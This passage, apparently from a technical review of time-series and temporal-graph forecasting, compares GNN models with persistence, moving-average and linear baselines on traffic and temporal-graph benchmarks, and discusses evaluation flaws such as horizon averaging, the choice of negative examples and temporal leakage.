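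| Road traffic | 24 hours | 0.698 | 0.429 |
| Electricity use | 24 hours | 0.454 | 0.369 |
| Electricity transformer (ETTm2) | 24 hours | 1.239 | 0.824 |

Each row uses one series and at most five test windows, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The last column is also biased towards the networks, because it shows only the one with the lowest test error out of six.

For exchange rates, persistence, which repeats the last rate, is a better simple baseline than the seasonal naive forecast, which had already beaten all six networks. Jerome and Simon set the cycle to five trading days, so the seasonal naive forecast repeated the last week's rates in order, and some of those rates were up to four days out of date. On a random walk, the average squared error over 30 days would be 17.5σ² for the seasonal naive forecast and 15.5σ² for persistence. Persistence should therefore reduce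 this error by about 11 per cent.

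## Road traffic: results at 15, 30 and 60 minutes

Bohra and Vijay tested persistence, a historical average, their own model ST-GFM and a retrained STAEformer on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, using the same test windows and code for all four. The historical average predicts each sensor's mean reading in the training data for the same five-minute slot of the week. STAEformer is an attention-based network that learns a set of numbers for each sensor and time of day. The table gives mean absolute errors in miles per hour.

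| Method | PEMS-BAY, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | METR-LA, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.301 | 1.649 | 2.173 | 3.557 | 4.153 | 5.145 |
| Historical average | 2.631 | 2.631 | 2.630 | 4.193 | 4.193 | 4.193 |
| STAEformer, retrained | 1.26 | 1.56 | 1.81 | 2.55 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| ST-GFM | 1.098 | 1.325 | 1.576 | 2.554 | 2.800 | 3.098 |

The persistence row probably doesn't show the errors at exactly 15, 30 and 60 minutes. At face value, STAEformer's error on PEMS-BAY is only 3 per cent lower than that of persistence at 15 minutes and 17 per cent lower at 60 minutes, compared with 28 and 38 per cent on METR-LA. The historical average becomes more accurate than persistence soon after 30 minutes on METR-LA, but not within the hour on PEMS-BAY.

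### Why the persistence errors look too low

The benchmark *DL-Traff* (2021) includes a baseline that copies the last 12 readings, in order, as the forecast for the next 12. The twelfth copied value is the last reading, so at 60 minutes this baseline is the same as persistence. Its error on PEMS-BAY is 3.04, 40 per cent higher than Bohra and Vijay's 2.173. Data preparation is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because DCRNN's 60-minute error in the same benchmark is 2.09, close to the 2.07 Li and colleagues published.

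The figures fit if Bohra and Vijay averaged the error over all steps up to each horizon. The 1.301 would then cover steps 1 to 3, the 1.649 steps 1 to 6, and the 2.173 steps 1 to 12. That implies an average error of

2 × 1.649 − 1.301 = 2.00

over steps 4 to 6, and

2 × 2.173 − 1.649 = 2.70

over steps 7 to 12. An error that averages 2.70 over the last six steps and is still rising would be about 3.0 at the twelfth, in line with *DL-Traff*. A smooth curve through these averages gives persistence an error of about 1.6 at 15 minutes and 2.2 at 30. The same calculation for METR-LA gives roughly 4.0, 5.1 and 6.8, and the *DL-Traff* figure at 60 minutes is 6.80.

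STAEformer's row seems to give errors at the individual horizons, not averages. All six are 3.7 to 3.9 per cent below the ones its developers published for those horizons, which is surprisingly uniform for a single retrained run. The table therefore seems to compare a model's error at each horizon with persistence's average error up to that horizon. On PEMS-BAY, STAEformer's error is lower than the estimates above for persistence by about 21 per cent at 15 minutes, 29 per cent at 30 and 40 per cent at 60.

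ST-GFM's scores may also be averages, though only the evaluation code could settle this. Bohra and Vijay describe evaluating each horizon by slicing the model's 12-step output, which could mean taking the first three steps and averaging them for the 15-minute score. If so, ST-GFM's 16 per cent lead over persistence on PEMS-BAY would still be a fair comparison, but it would describe the first 15 minutes as a whole. Its lead over STAEformer would be largely an artefact of the averaging.

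The estimates also change the horizon at which the historical average becomes more accurate than persistence. That horizon would be just over 15 minutes on METR-LA and about 45 minutes on PEMS-BAY.

### Weekends and missing readings

Persistence should do better at weekends, when traffic is calmer. On PEMS-BAY, its error in the 60-minute column falls by 46 per cent, from 2.173 to 1.169. On METR-LA, it falls by only 1 per cent, although the historical average's error falls by 17 per cent.

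Missing readings are a likely reason, because METR-LA stores them as zeros and persistence may repeat those zeros on any day of the week. Bohra and Vijay left zeros out of their historical average, which has an error of 4.19 on METR-LA. The historical average in *DL-Traff* has an error of 11.0 on the same dataset, which suggests that zeros distorted its baselines too. Part of the models' large lead over persistence on METR-LA may therefore come from handling missing data better. The PEMS-BAY results are a better guide to how well the models forecast.

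In one training run, ST-GFM's 60-minute error on METR-LA was 3.112 on the full test set and 2.581 at weekends. Its lead over persistence was larger at weekends, at 49.1 per cent compared with 39.5, but its lead over the historical average, the stronger simple forecast, was about 26 per cent in both cases.

### Persistence at exactly 60 minutes

*DL-Traff* allows a fair comparison at 60 minutes because its copying baseline is equivalent to persistence at that horizon. The table shows mean absolute errors on PEMS-BAY and on PEMSD7M, which contains weekday speeds from 228 Californian sensors.

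| Method | PEMS-BAY | PEMSD7M |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 3.33 | 3.93 |
| Persistence | 3.04 | 5.02 |
| LSTNet | 2.97 | 6.62 |
| DCRNN | 2.09 | 3.67 |
| Graph WaveNet | 1.99 | 3.27 |

DCRNN's error is 31 per cent lower than persistence's on PEMS-BAY and 27 per cent lower on PEMSD7M. Graph WaveNet's is 35 per cent lower on both. But on PEMSD7M the historical average is a much stronger baseline than persistence, and DCRNN beats it by only 6 per cent. LSTNet, a neural network for multiple series that doesn't use a road graph, does worse than both persistence and the historical average on that dataset.

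The copying baseline is misleading at shorter horizons. Every value it copies is an hour older than the target, so its error on PEMS-BAY is about 3.05 at 15 and 30 minutes as well as at 60. DCRNN's error at 15 minutes is 55 per cent lower than that, but the estimated error of persistence is only about half the baseline's. Later papers include the same baseline. *Heterogeneity-Informed Meta-Parameter Learning for Spatiotemporal Time Series Forecasting* (2024), for example, lists its error on METR-LA as 6.80 at both 30 and 60 minutes.

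*DL-Traff* also tests forecasts one time step ahead for taxi and bicycle trips between areas of a city. For these forecasts, copying the last step is plain persistence. On taxi data from Beijing, persistence had a mean absolute error of 13.4, compared with 13.8 for a simple convolutional network and 9.9 for the best model. On New York taxi data, the figures were 6.5, 6.9 and 4.4. The convolutional network had a lower RMSE than persistence on both datasets, so which of the two looks better again depends on the error measure.

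### DCRNN at 15 and 30 minutes

Li and colleagues reported DCRNN errors of 1.38, 1.74 and 2.07 on PEMS-BAY at 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Compared with Bohra and Vijay's persistence row, DCRNN appears to be about 6 per cent worse at the first two horizons and 5 per cent better at the third. But the scores come from different pipelines, and models that Bohra and Vijay retrained scored 3.7 to 7.7 per cent better in their pipeline than in the original papers. The comparison therefore would not show that DCRNN does worse than persistence, even if the persistence row did give errors at those exact horizons.

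DCRNN's scores also changed after publication. According to a copy of its code documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a bug fix in October 2018 lowered its PEMS-BAY errors to 1.31, 1.66 and 1.98. Later papers, including Bohra and Vijay's, still quote the old figures. With the corrected scores and the estimates for persistence, DCRNN's error is lower than persistence's by about 18 per cent at 15 minutes, 25 per cent at 30 and 35 per cent at 60, so the apparent loss at short horizons is almost certainly an artefact.

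The documentation also gives DCRNN's five-minute error as 0.85. Together with the 15-minute error of 1.31, this implies an average of about 1.09 over the first three steps. ST-GFM (2026) scores 1.098 at 15 minutes. If that score is an average, ST-GFM is about as accurate as DCRNN on PEMS-BAY over the first 15 minutes.

Among the baselines that Li and colleagues included, the simple ones were weak at long horizons:

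| Method | METR-LA, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| ARIMA | 3.99 | 5.15 | 6.90 | 1.62 | 2.33 | 3.38 |
| Vector autoregression | 4.42 | 5.41 | 6.52 | 1.74 | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| LSTM | 3.44 | 3.77 | 4.37 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 2.37 |
| DCRNN | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 1.38 | 1.74 | 2.07 |

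ARIMA's errors are close to those estimated for persistence at most horizons, so its parameters seem to have added little. The vector autoregression, a linear model that takes the last three readings from every sensor, is worse than ARIMA at 15 minutes but better at 60. The LSTM has a larger error than ARIMA on PEMS-BAY at 15 minutes, 2.05 against 1.62, and probably does worse than persistence there. DCRNN's error is 33 per cent lower than the LSTM's at that horizon, but part of this gain may be due to the LSTM's poor short-range forecasts.

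### Linear models tuned for each sensor

Martin and colleagues tested how much of the GNNs' advantage would remain against better linear models. Their AR(12) model forecasts each sensor from its own last 12 readings, with a separate regression for each horizon. They used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to limit estimation error, and chose the amount of shrinkage using validation data. A second version adds sine and cosine terms for the time of day, which the neural networks also receive.

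Martin and colleagues compared these models on METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and four sets of Californian traffic counts (PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08). The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over all 12 steps. The scores for STID, Graph WaveNet and D²STGNN come from *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023), which tuned each model's training settings on each dataset. Martin and colleagues ran the other models themselves.

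| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(12) | 4.10 | 2.25 | 21.60 | 27.79 | 31.54 | 22.42 |
| AR(12) with time of day | 3.75 | 2.07 | 17.08 | 22.01 | 24.52 | 17.90 |
| LSTM | 3.38 | 1.73 | 16.40 | 20.64 | 22.92 | 16.85 |
| STID | 3.12 | 1.56 | 15.33 | 18.35 | 19.61 | 14.21 |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.03 | 1.59 | 14.59 | 18.80 | 20.44 | 14.67 |
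| D²STGNN | 2.88 | 1.52 | 14.63 | 18.32 | 19.49 | 14.10 |

Adding the time of day cut the linear model's error by 8 to 9 per cent on the speed data and by 20 to 22 per cent on the traffic counts. A GNN that receives the time of day can therefore beat a linear model that doesn't, even if its graph contributes nothing. Graph WaveNet's error is still 15 to 23 per cent below that of the linear model with time of day.

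The small LSTM, which also forecasts each sensor from its own past, closes about half of that gap on METR-LA and 70 per cent of it on PEMS-BAY, but only 28 to 43 per cent on the traffic counts. Graph WaveNet's error is 8 to 13 per cent lower than the LSTM's, but Martin and colleagues gave the LSTM only eight hidden units, so a larger one might do better.

STID, a stronger own-history model, is a simple feed-forward network that receives a sensor's recent readings, a learned identity for that sensor, the time of day and the day of the week. It has a lower error than Graph WaveNet on four of the six datasets, but it has the advantage of receiving the day of the week. D²STGNN, a GNN, also receives the day of the week, so it is a fairer comparison. Its error is 8 per cent below STID's on METR-LA, 5 per cent below on PEMS03 and 3 per cent below on PEMS-BAY, but less than 1 per cent below on the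 other three. These models also differ in ways other than the graph, so the contribution of the edges can be isolated only by retraining the same model without them.

Martin and colleagues did not include persistence in these traffic tests. If Bohra and Vijay's 60-minute column is a 12-step average, it can be compared with this table, and persistence's error of 2.17 on PEMS-BAY is slightly lower than AR(12)'s 2.25. This can happen because AR(12) is fitted by least squares, which minimises squared error, while the table reports absolute error. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program that *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* also tested, averages 2.10 on PEMS-BAY and 5.03 on METR-LA, only 2 to 3 per cent below persistence.

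### Training a GNN to correct a linear forecast

Martin and colleagues then trained networks to predict the linear model's errors. The final forecast is

ŷ(T+h) = ŷ_AR(T+h) + ê(T+h),

where ŷ_AR is the linear forecast and ê is the network's correction. The network receives the linear model's recent errors at every sensor, and its final layers also receive the linear model's forecast for the next step. If traffic at one sensor has just slowed more than its own history suggested, message passing can carry that surprise to its neighbours.

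With Graph WaveNet as the correcting network, the average errors were 14.38 on PEMS03, 18.46 on PEMS04, 20.21 on PEMS07 and 13.95 on PEMS08. These are 1 to 5 per cent lower than plain Graph WaveNet's errors in the table. On METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, the corrected forecasts were about 1 per cent worse, at 3.06 and 1.60. Martin and colleagues suggest that the linear model works better on the traffic counts because autocorrelation lasts longer in them.

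The gain is uncertain because Martin and colleagues ran the combined model themselves but took the scores for plain Graph WaveNet from the earlier benchmark. Results can differ by up to 5 per cent between pipelines. D²STGNN and STID both have lower errors than the combined models on PEMS04 and PEMS07, although Martin and colleagues write that the combined models consistently beat the others, including those that use the day of the week as an input.

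### Chickenpox, deliveries and page views

Linear models come closer to GNNs on three smaller datasets that researchers often use to test GNNs. Chickenpox has weekly case counts for 20 regions over ten years, PedalMe has weekly deliveries in 15 areas over 36 weeks, and WikiMaths has daily visits to 1,068 Wikipedia pages over two years. The task is to forecast the next value from the last four weeks, or from the last eight days for WikiMaths. Martin and colleagues tested models on the last 10 per cent of each dataset and reported mean squared errors on standardised data.

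| Model | Chickenpox | PedalMe | WikiMaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.827 | 1.676 | 0.479 |
| ARIMA with Fourier terms | 0.728 | 1.556 | 0.470 |
| LSTM | 0.825 | 1.405 | 0.504 |
| GConvGRU | 0.779 | 1.372 | 0.443 |
| Graph WaveNet | 0.799 | 1.424 | 0.431 |
| TDE-GNN | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.565 |
| GConvGRU correcting ARIMA with Fourier terms | 0.722 | 1.478 | 0.438 |
| LSTM correcting ARIMA with Fourier terms | 0.713 | 1.516 | 0.443 |

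On Chickenpox, GConvGRU, a GNN, beats plain ARIMA by 6 per cent. Adding Fourier terms (sine and cosine waves that follow the yearly cycle) to ARIMA reverses that result. The best forecast combines ARIMA, these terms and an LSTM, without using the graph. Of the three GNNs, only TDE-GNN also received information about the time of year. Much of the improvement may therefore come from that information.

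GNNs are still ahead on WikiMaths, where Graph WaveNet's error is 8 per cent below that of the best ARIMA model. Correcting ARIMA's errors helped the LSTM much more than it helped GConvGRU, lowering the LSTM's error from 0.504 to 0.443, the same as plain GConvGRU's. Much of GConvGRU's advantage over the LSTM may therefore come from modelling each page's own history better.

TDE-GNN has about half the error of any other model on PedalMe. But the test period covers only three or four weeks in 15 areas, too little data to support a general conclusion.

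### Datasets that contain changes instead of levels

The software library PyTorch Geometric Temporal distributes the Chickenpox and PedalMe datasets as differences, y(t) − y(t−1). Anyone who forecasts the next value in the Chickenpox data is therefore predicting the change in cases, not the number of cases.

Because the Chickenpox data are differences, repeating the last value assumes that cases will keep rising or falling at the same rate. True persistence, which assumes that the number of cases will stay the same, predicts a change of zero. If the changes average zero and have variance γ, the expected squared error is γ for the zero forecast and 2γ(1 − ρ(1)) for repeating the last change, where ρ(1) is the autocorrelation at a lag of one week. Martin and colleagues found that this autocorrelation is strongly negative, so repeating the last change has more than twice the squared error of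 true persistence. A model could easily beat that baseline without being any better than true persistence.

On standardised differences, the zero forecast should have a mean squared error of about 1, depending on how much the test period varies. Six of the eleven GNNs in Martin and colleagues' larger comparison scored between 1.03 and 1.08, so they probably did no better than persistence. The six include all five models that merge a node's own value with its neighbours' values. This fits the results on artificial data, because a model needs a separate negative weight on the node's own value to forecast a reversal of the last change.

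Differencing removes slow movements in the number of cases and makes week-to-week noise more prominent. Martin and colleagues found strong autocorrelation up to 12 weeks in the original counts, and a clearer relationship between neighbours' past values and a region's future cases than in the differences. When they retrained all the models on the original counts, the gap between training and test error was clearly smaller than on the differences for ten of the eleven GNNs, but slightly larger for both ARIMA models.

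ARIMA with Fourier terms still had the lowest test error on the original counts, at 0.510. The best GNN, DCRNN, had an error of 0.525. These errors are in units of the variance of the counts, so they aren't comparable with the errors on the differences. Martin and colleagues recommend that future studies use the original counts.

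## Graphs whose links change: repeating the last links and weights

Unlike the traffic data, where the sensors and links stay fixed and only the readings change, a temporal graph has links that appear and disappear. Its data are a stream of timestamped events, such as emails between employees or payments between accounts, and the task is to forecast later events from earlier ones.

Link prediction asks whether a source node will interact with a particular destination at a particular time. Node affinity prediction asks how a node's interactions over some future period will divide among all possible destinations. If w(u,v) is the total weight of node u's interactions with node v in that period, the affinity of u for v is its share of the total:

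y(u,v) = w(u,v) / Σ_z w(u,z).

Someone who plays 60 rock songs, 30 jazz songs and 10 pop songs has affinities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

A persistence forecast for links predicts that the pairs that interacted in the last time step will interact again in the next. For affinities, it repeats the node's most recent shares, while a moving average uses the mean of several recent sets of shares.

### EdgeBank and the choice of negative examples

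When timestamps are accurate to the second, few pairs interact twice in a row, so a useful baseline needs to store links for longer. *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed EdgeBank, which predicts a link for every pair it has stored and no others. One version stores every past link, and the other stores only those from a recent window as long as the test period. Neither version can predict a pair's first link. PopTrack, a baseline described in *Base3* (2025), can do so by favouring popular destinations.

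Testing a link predictor also requires negatives, which are links that did not occur. The usual method takes each true link, keeps its source and time, and picks a random destination. Most graphs are sparse, so the new pair has usually never interacted, and EdgeBank correctly rejects it.

A common score is the AUC, the probability that a true link gets a higher score than a negative, with ties counting as half. EdgeBank gives only scores of 0 and 1, so its AUC is

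(1 + p − q)/2,

where p is the share of true links in its memory and q is the share of negatives in its memory. With random negatives in a sparse graph, q is close to 0. Historical negatives are pairs that interacted in the past but not at the time in question. If all of them are in EdgeBank's memory, q is 1 and the AUC can't exceed 0.5, even if every true link is a repeat.

The AUCs in *New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (2023) fit this formula exactly. The table compares EdgeBank with TGN, a widely used temporal graph network, on three datasets. Inductive negatives are pairs that interact during the test period but not during training.

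| Dataset | EdgeBank, historical negatives | EdgeBank, inductive negatives | TGN, historical | TGN, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.054 | 0.554 | 0.800 | 0.626 |
| Second | 0.303 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.663 |
| Third | 0.258 | 0.758 | 0.825 | 0.671 |

EdgeBank's AUC rises by exactly 0.5 each time, as expected if q falls from 1 to 0. On the second and third datasets, EdgeBank is far worse than TGN with one kind of negative and clearly better with the other.

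Poursafaei and colleagues found similar reversals comparing EdgeBank with five networks on 13 datasets. On data about trade between countries, the windowed EdgeBank had an AUC of 0.67 with random negatives, and CAWN, a network that follows random walks through past links, had 0.96. With historical negatives, EdgeBank scored 0.81 and the best network 0.61. On LastFM, a record of who listens to which songs, CAWN's AUC fell from 0.97 with random negatives to 0.40 with historical ones.

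The right negatives depend on the purpose of the forecast. In an example from Poursafaei and colleagues, predicting that nobody will fly from the North Pole to the South Pole this week is easy but useless. Predicting whether a regular commuter flight will be cancelled is more useful, and historical negatives test that ability. *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (2026) reports results for random, historical and inductive negatives separately, so readers can see such reversals.

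### Link prediction in the Temporal Graph Benchmark

*Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues, 2023) turned link prediction into a ranking task. The model ranks the true destination among many false ones, normally half historical and half random. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on.

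| Dataset | Test links absent from training | EdgeBank, full memory | EdgeBank, recent window | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2% | 0.167 | 0.387 | 0.705 |
| Wikipedia edits | 11% | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.749 |
| Cryptocurrency payments | 12% | 0.359 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| Reddit replies | 82% | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.379 |
| Amazon reviews | 99% | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.521 |

EdgeBank is nearly useless on the Amazon data, where almost every link is new. On cryptocurrency payments, its windowed version almost matches the best network, whose score varied by 0.037 between training runs. EdgeBank does poorly on flights, even though almost every route in the test period also appears in training, because it can't tell which routes will operate on a given day.

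Some papers still use easier tests. *SiST-GNN* (Roy and Dasgupta, 2026) ranks each true link against 1,000 destinations drawn uniformly at random. A parameter-free persistence baseline would score a pair 1 if it interacted in the last snapshot of the graph and 0 otherwise. Suppose 30 per cent of links repeat from one snapshot to the next. If none of the random pairs interacted in the last snapshot, the baseline has an MRR of about 0.31. If ten of the 1,000 did, they tie with every repeated link and the MRR falls to about 0.09.

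Roy and Dasgupta found that their network, SiST-GNN, was the best learned method on five of six datasets in a test where models keep training as new snapshots arrive. Its MRR was up to 158 per cent higher than the strongest earlier method's. But a lead over other learned methods doesn't show that a network beats repeating the last snapshot, especially when the negatives are this easy.

### Node affinity in the Temporal Graph Benchmark

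The benchmark's four affinity datasets cover agricultural trade between countries, the music genres people listen to, the Reddit communities where they post, and the cryptocurrency tokens they trade. The benchmark scores forecasts with NDCG@10, which measures how well a forecast ranks its top ten destinations. It divides the true share of the destination at rank i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total. For the listener above, a forecast that places pop correctly but puts jazz ahead of rock scores 0.87.

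Huang and colleagues compared persistence and a moving average with two trained networks:

| Method | Trade | Genres | Reddit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.855 | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.430 |
| Moving average | 0.823 | 0.509 | 0.559 | 0.508 |
| TGN | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.315 | 0.169 |
| DyRep | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.312 | 0.141 |

Persistence was best on the trade dataset, and the moving average was best on the other three. This fits the earlier analysis of noise. A country's yearly trade adds up many transactions and changes slowly, so including older years in an average mostly adds lag. One person's recent listening is a small, noisy sample, so averaging it with earlier listening gives a more reliable estimate.

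### Why TGN can't represent persistence

TGN keeps a list of numbers, called a memory, for each node, and every memory starts at zero. When one node sends another an event, TGN computes a message for each node from their two memories, the elapsed time and the event's features, then uses the messages to update the memories.

To forecast a node's affinities, TGN combines the node's memory with its neighbours' memories and the features of their shared events. The function that combines them, such as a sum, ignores the neighbours' order. The result is a vector z, which a final network converts into a score for every possible destination.

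Tjandra, Barbero and Bronstein (2024), in *Enhancing the Expressivity of Temporal Graph Networks through Source-Target Identification*, proved that no choice of weights can make this design reproduce persistence over messages, which repeats the last message between each pair of nodes. Their proof compares two histories of three nodes:

1. In history A, node 1 sends an event of size 10 to node 2 and later one of size 2 to node 3. Persistence forecasts 10 for node 2 and 2 for node 3.
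2. History B swaps the recipients but keeps the sizes and times. Persistence now forecasts 2 for node 2 and 10 for node 3.
3. TGN's messages don't identify the sender or recipient. Node 1 therefore gets the same messages in both histories and ends up with the same memory.
4. Node 2's memory in history A is the same as node 3's in history B, and vice versa.
5. Node 1's neighbours therefore supply the same collection of memories and event sizes in both histories. Because the combining function ignores order, z is also the same.
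6. The final network must then give the same scores in both histories, but persistence requires different ones.

A moving average over the last k messages fails for the same reason, which we can show by replacing each event with a series of at least k events. Any autoregression over those k messages also fails, even though it can weight them unequally. Some graph layers for fixed networks blur a node's last value by averaging it with its neighbours' values, whereas TGN does not retain which destination each value belongs to.

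The proof assumes that no features distinguish the nodes and that the forecast uses only node 1's vector. A link predictor that also reads the destination's vector could distinguish these two histories, because node 2's memory differs between them.

Tjandra and colleagues removed the limit in TGNv2 by adding the identities of the source and destination to every message. The memory can then keep the last k values for each possible destination. When an event for node j arrives, the network shifts j's stored values by one place, drops the oldest and adds the new one. Reading the latest value gives persistence, averaging all k gives a moving average, and other weights give an autoregression.

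This construction shows that TGNv2 can represent persistence, but not that it will learn to do so in training. Representing persistence this way takes one number in memory per node. The trade data needs 255 numbers, and the trained model's memory had 784. The token data needs 61,756, but the trained model's memory had only 1,024.

### TGNv2, NAVIS and DyNA-Mixer

The next table shows how later models compare with the better of the two simple forecasts on each dataset, using the benchmark's original evaluation.

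| Method | Trade | Genres | Reddit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of persistence and moving average | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.559 | 0.508 |
| TGN, retuned | 0.409 | 0.423 | 0.408 | 0.200 |
| TGNv2 | 0.735 | 0.469 | 0.507 | 0.294 |
| NAVIS, from past interactions | 0.863 | 0.520 | 0.552 | 0.444 |
| NAVIS, from past shares | 0.863 | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.513 |
| DyNA-Mixer | 0.869 | 0.544 | 0.590 | 0.523 |

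Tjandra and colleagues trained TGN and TGNv2 with the same settings, so the gain on trade, from 0.409 to 0.735, comes from adding identities. TGNv2 still did worse than the simple forecasts on all four datasets. Those forecasts use past shares, whereas TGNv2 uses individual events. A moving average that also uses events scored 0.777, 0.472, 0.481 and 0.415, and TGNv2 beat it only on Reddit. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that TGNv2 loses information because it keeps only a node's last message from each batch of 200 events.

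NAVIS, which Or Feldman and colleagues presented in 2026, updates its forecast with a learned linear rule that includes persistence and exponential smoothing as special cases. *Institutional Equity Holdings Prediction Using Node Affinities of Dynamic Graphs* (2026) explains that NAVIS also has a state shared by the whole graph and trains on the ranking of the destinations.

*DyNA-Mixer* (Zheng, Wang and Lin, 2026) treats the past shares of each source-destination pair as a time series. It forecasts each series with TimeMixer, a network that processes data at several time scales. A graph component adds a weighted average of the histories of related pairs.

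DyNA-Mixer has the highest scores in the table, but its lead over NAVIS is smaller than Zheng and colleagues report. They report a 17.8 per cent improvement on the token data over the version of NAVIS that uses past interactions, which scores 0.444. DyNA-Mixer uses past shares, and its improvement over the version of NAVIS that also uses them, which scores 0.513, is only 1.9 per cent.

Most of DyNA-Mixer's accuracy comes from each pair's own history. When Zheng and colleagues removed the graph component, the score fell by 0.008 on trade and tokens and by 0.002 on genres and Reddit. They ran this comparison with only one random seed.

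### Future information in the benchmark

The evaluation behind all these affinity scores leaks future information, according to an audit by Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*. On genres, Reddit and tokens, each target covers a single day about five days ahead, not the following week as the documentation says. The evaluation code gives models each day's true shares before the next forecast, about five days before a real forecaster would have them. Persistence therefore repeats the shares from the day before the target day, which turns a forecast about six days ahead into a one-day forecast.

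Wang and colleagues corrected the timing and recalculated the scores:

| Method | Genres, original | Corrected | Reddit, original | Corrected | Tokens, original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.369 | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.362 |
| Moving average | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.559 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.451 |
| NAVIS, from past shares | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.569 | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.439 |
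| NAVIS, from past interactions | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Blend of simple averages | 0.542 | 0.530 | 0.580 | 0.561 | 0.513 | 0.454 |

The correction lowers the score of every method that uses past shares. NAVIS now does better with past interactions, and on tokens the moving average beats both versions of NAVIS. A weighted blend of simple averages over past shares and past interactions scores highest. It has no trained network, only weights chosen on validation data. Wang and colleagues refitted these weights after the correction but did not retune NAVIS, which may favour the blend.

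They did not test DyNA-Mixer, but its scores would probably fall too, because it also uses past shares as soon as the evaluation code releases them. Even with the original timing, the blend scored only 0.002 below DyNA-Mixer on genres and 0.010 below it on the other two datasets.

On the trade dataset, models that read interactions receive the whole target year's trade before forecasting that year's shares. This leak doesn't affect persistence or the moving average. Adding up the leaked trades gives a perfect score of 1.000, but TGN gained only about 0.006 from them. TGN is therefore weak on this dataset even when it has the information it needs, which is what we would expect from a model that can't connect amounts with trading partners.

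The 2023 conclusion that simple forecasts beat TGN holds only partly after the correction. On the other three datasets, the leak barely affects models that read interactions, so TGN's scores there should be about right, and the moving average still scores well above them. Persistence was already slightly behind TGN on genres. The correction widens that gap and also puts persistence just behind TGN on Reddit.

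### Training on a graph that never changes

Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025), in *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?*, tested whether link predictors can learn persistence from a graph that never changes. They took one snapshot of a real graph, such as a month of emails at the energy company Enron, and repeated it for 10 to 100 time steps. They trained eight models on these data, then had them predict links for every possible pair of nodes. Repeating the last snapshot would give a perfect score.

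All eight models eventually gave higher average probabilities to the pairs in the snapshot than to other pairs. But only CAWN and DyGFormer reproduced the graph reliably, after ten repetitions. Both explicitly use the record of which nodes have interacted before. The other six, including TGN, still had low accuracy after 50 repetitions, even when their average probabilities for the two groups of pairs were clearly different.

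A misplaced cut-off between "link" and "no link" could explain part of this gap. The models were trained on equal numbers of links and non-links, although real links are far rarer than non-links. In a separate experiment on real graphs with this balance, Hayes and colleagues found that the models predicted far too many links, often by several orders of magnitude. A benchmark that only ranks candidates would not detect this error.

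Hayes and colleagues also trained the models on a graph that alternated between two snapshots. On a network of messages between students, CAWN and DyGFormer gave high probabilities to every link from either snapshot at every step, just as EdgeBank would. GraphMixer and TCL, which had failed to reproduce the constant graph reliably, quickly learned which links belonged to which step. Success on a constant graph therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned when links recur.

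## Do the neighbours carry information beyond a node's own past?

Neighbours improve a forecast only if their readings contain useful information that the node's own past doesn't. Traffic at two sensors on the same road usually slows down at around the same time, but each sensor's own last reading already reflects most of what the two have in common. Before training any GNN, we can check whether the neighbours' readings add useful information.

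### Two correlated nodes

Suppose that nodes i and j both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their values at the same moment have a correlation of 0.95. Node i follows

xᵢ(t+1) = 0.88xᵢ(t) + 0.10xⱼ(t) + εᵢ(t+1),

and node j follows the same equation with the two nodes swapped. Nothing in the past predicts the shocks ε. The neighbour does affect the node here, so a forecast that leaves it out must lose some accuracy.

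Node i's autocorrelation at one step is 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.975. Its next value has a correlation of 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 = 0.936 with the neighbour's current value. These correlations determine the one-step squared errors:

| Forecast of node i | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Best forecast from the neighbour's last value alone | 0.1239 |
| Persistence | 0.0500 |
| Best forecast from the node's own last value | 0.0494 |
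| Best forecast from the node's whole history | 0.0493 |
| Best forecast from both nodes' last values | 0.0484 |

On its own, the neighbour's last value explains 88 per cent of the variance in the node's next value. But adding it to the node's own last value reduces the squared error by only 2 per cent, from 0.0494 to 0.0484. The node's own value already accounts for 0.95², or 90 per cent, of the variance in the neighbour's value, and only the remaining 10 per cent is new. With a weight b on the neighbour and a correlation r between the nodes, the squared error falls by

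b²(1 − r²),

which here is 0.01 × 0.0975, or just under 0.001.

The gain from including the neighbour is larger a few steps ahead because the neighbour's effect builds up over time. It peaks at 4.4 per cent at five steps, then shrinks as new shocks accumulate. Estimation error can cancel out the gain. At one step, a forecaster needs about 50 observations for the gain to offset this error.

### Partial correlation with the neighbours

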